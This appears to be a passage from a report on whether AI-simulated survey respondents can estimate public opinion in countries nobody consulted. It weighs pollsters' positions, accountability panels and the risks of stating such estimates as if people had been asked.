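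Polling companies disagree about whether to use simulated respondents. "We only interview real people," Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, said in a May 2026 Q&A. 50+1 excludes even polls that mix real and simulated respondents. Gallup is working with Simile to compare simulated answers with those of its own panel, and considers the early results good enough to continue, particularly on topics close to those covered in the original interviews. Ipsos is testing simulated respondents with Stanford University, first in the United States and later elsewhere. YouGov already sells a product that builds an AI twin of each panel member and has real members check the output, but it warns that simulated respondents can't have a margin of error and may mislead when used alone.

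Companies on both sides of the debate over simulated respondents have commercial interests. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulations with the answers of 1,500 adults and found that the simulations failed on most novel questions. Its publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people. Gallup, Ipsos and YouGov are more optimistic about simulation, but their projects all rely on panels of real respondents, which an organizer doesn't have in an unconsulted country.

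The Collective Intelligence Project stands between Pew's refusal and the sellers' enthusiasm. It accepts that AI systems will increasingly act on behalf of individuals and groups, but wants developers to first prove that the systems represent those people accurately. It also wants the systems to follow "democratic, fiduciary rules," meaning they would owe a duty to the people they represent, as a trustee does.

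Its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework addresses only the first demand. In Pitkin's terms, it measures resemblance, and it gives the group no way to reject the model's picture of it. For individuals, the project imagines a test that an agent passes if the person can't tell its choices from their own, which makes the person the judge. An unconsulted public has no equivalent test. Agnew and colleagues propose something closer to accountability, in which participants help set a project's agenda and then monitor whether their substitutes present their views. Organizers would have to reach people in the country, but perhaps only a few dozen. For example, a panel of Moroccans could review each estimate and publish their objections next to it.

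### What depends on the estimate

How much these objections matter depends on what an organizer does with the number.

| Use | Cost of a wrong estimate | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to consult next | Interviews in a less useful place | The organizers, partly, once real answers arrive |
| Piloting questions | A flaw survives into the real survey | Interviewers and respondents |
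| Setting a provisional default | People live with an unsuitable setting | Users, if they can change it and complain |
| Claiming that a public supports a rule | A public gets the blame or credit for a view it doesn't hold | Possibly nobody |

Estimates are useful for choosing where to consult next, because they lead to real interviews. The organizers should look for countries where the answer could change a decision. Suppose a developer will permit rule-breaking only where most people support it. If a country's estimated support is 20%, give or take 15 points, a majority is unlikely and there is little reason to consult there. An estimate of 48% with the same margin could fall on either side of the threshold, so that country is worth consulting. But cultural proxies and simulated respondents both tend to make unusual publics look typical, so the organizers should also pick a few countries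 at random. Otherwise they would miss the publics that their method misjudges most.

Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They treat pretesting as the safest use of simulated responses and full replacement of human respondents as the most dangerous. A simulated run can find contradictory questions or instructions that send people to the wrong page, but it can't show whether a farmer who has never used a chatbot understands a question. The organizers should also avoid dropping a question because the simulated respondents agreed about it, since the agreement may come from the model.

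A rough estimate can be enough to choose a provisional default. Suppose a developer must choose between a strict setting and a permissive one, and the wrong setting is twice as bad for people who want the strict one as for people who want the permissive one. If s is the share who want the strict setting, that setting does less harm overall when 2s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above one third. An estimate of 58%, give or take 20 points, supports the strict setting, because the whole interval lies above one third. But the factor of two is itself a judgment about how much each mistake matters to Moroccans, and neither method in this report estimates it. The developer should therefore let users change the setting, record complaints by country, and set a date for reviewing it.

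A claim that a public supports a rule is different, because it justifies a decision in those people's name. Readers will take "58% of Moroccans support this rule" to mean that somebody asked them, and people who repeat the number may leave out a footnote saying it is an estimate. In August 2026, an organization was reported to have admitted inventing polls as a "short-term social experiment" (AAPOR, 2026). At least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had passed them on. Those numbers were fraudulent, unlike an honest estimate, but the episode shows how readily people repeat a percentage without checking whether anyone was asked.

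The sentence reporting the estimate therefore has to include the warning: "We interviewed nobody in Morocco. Based on answers from 24 other countries, we estimate that 58% of Moroccan adults would want this rule, give or take 20 points." A developer who finds that estimate too weak to support a decision needs to interview Moroccans.
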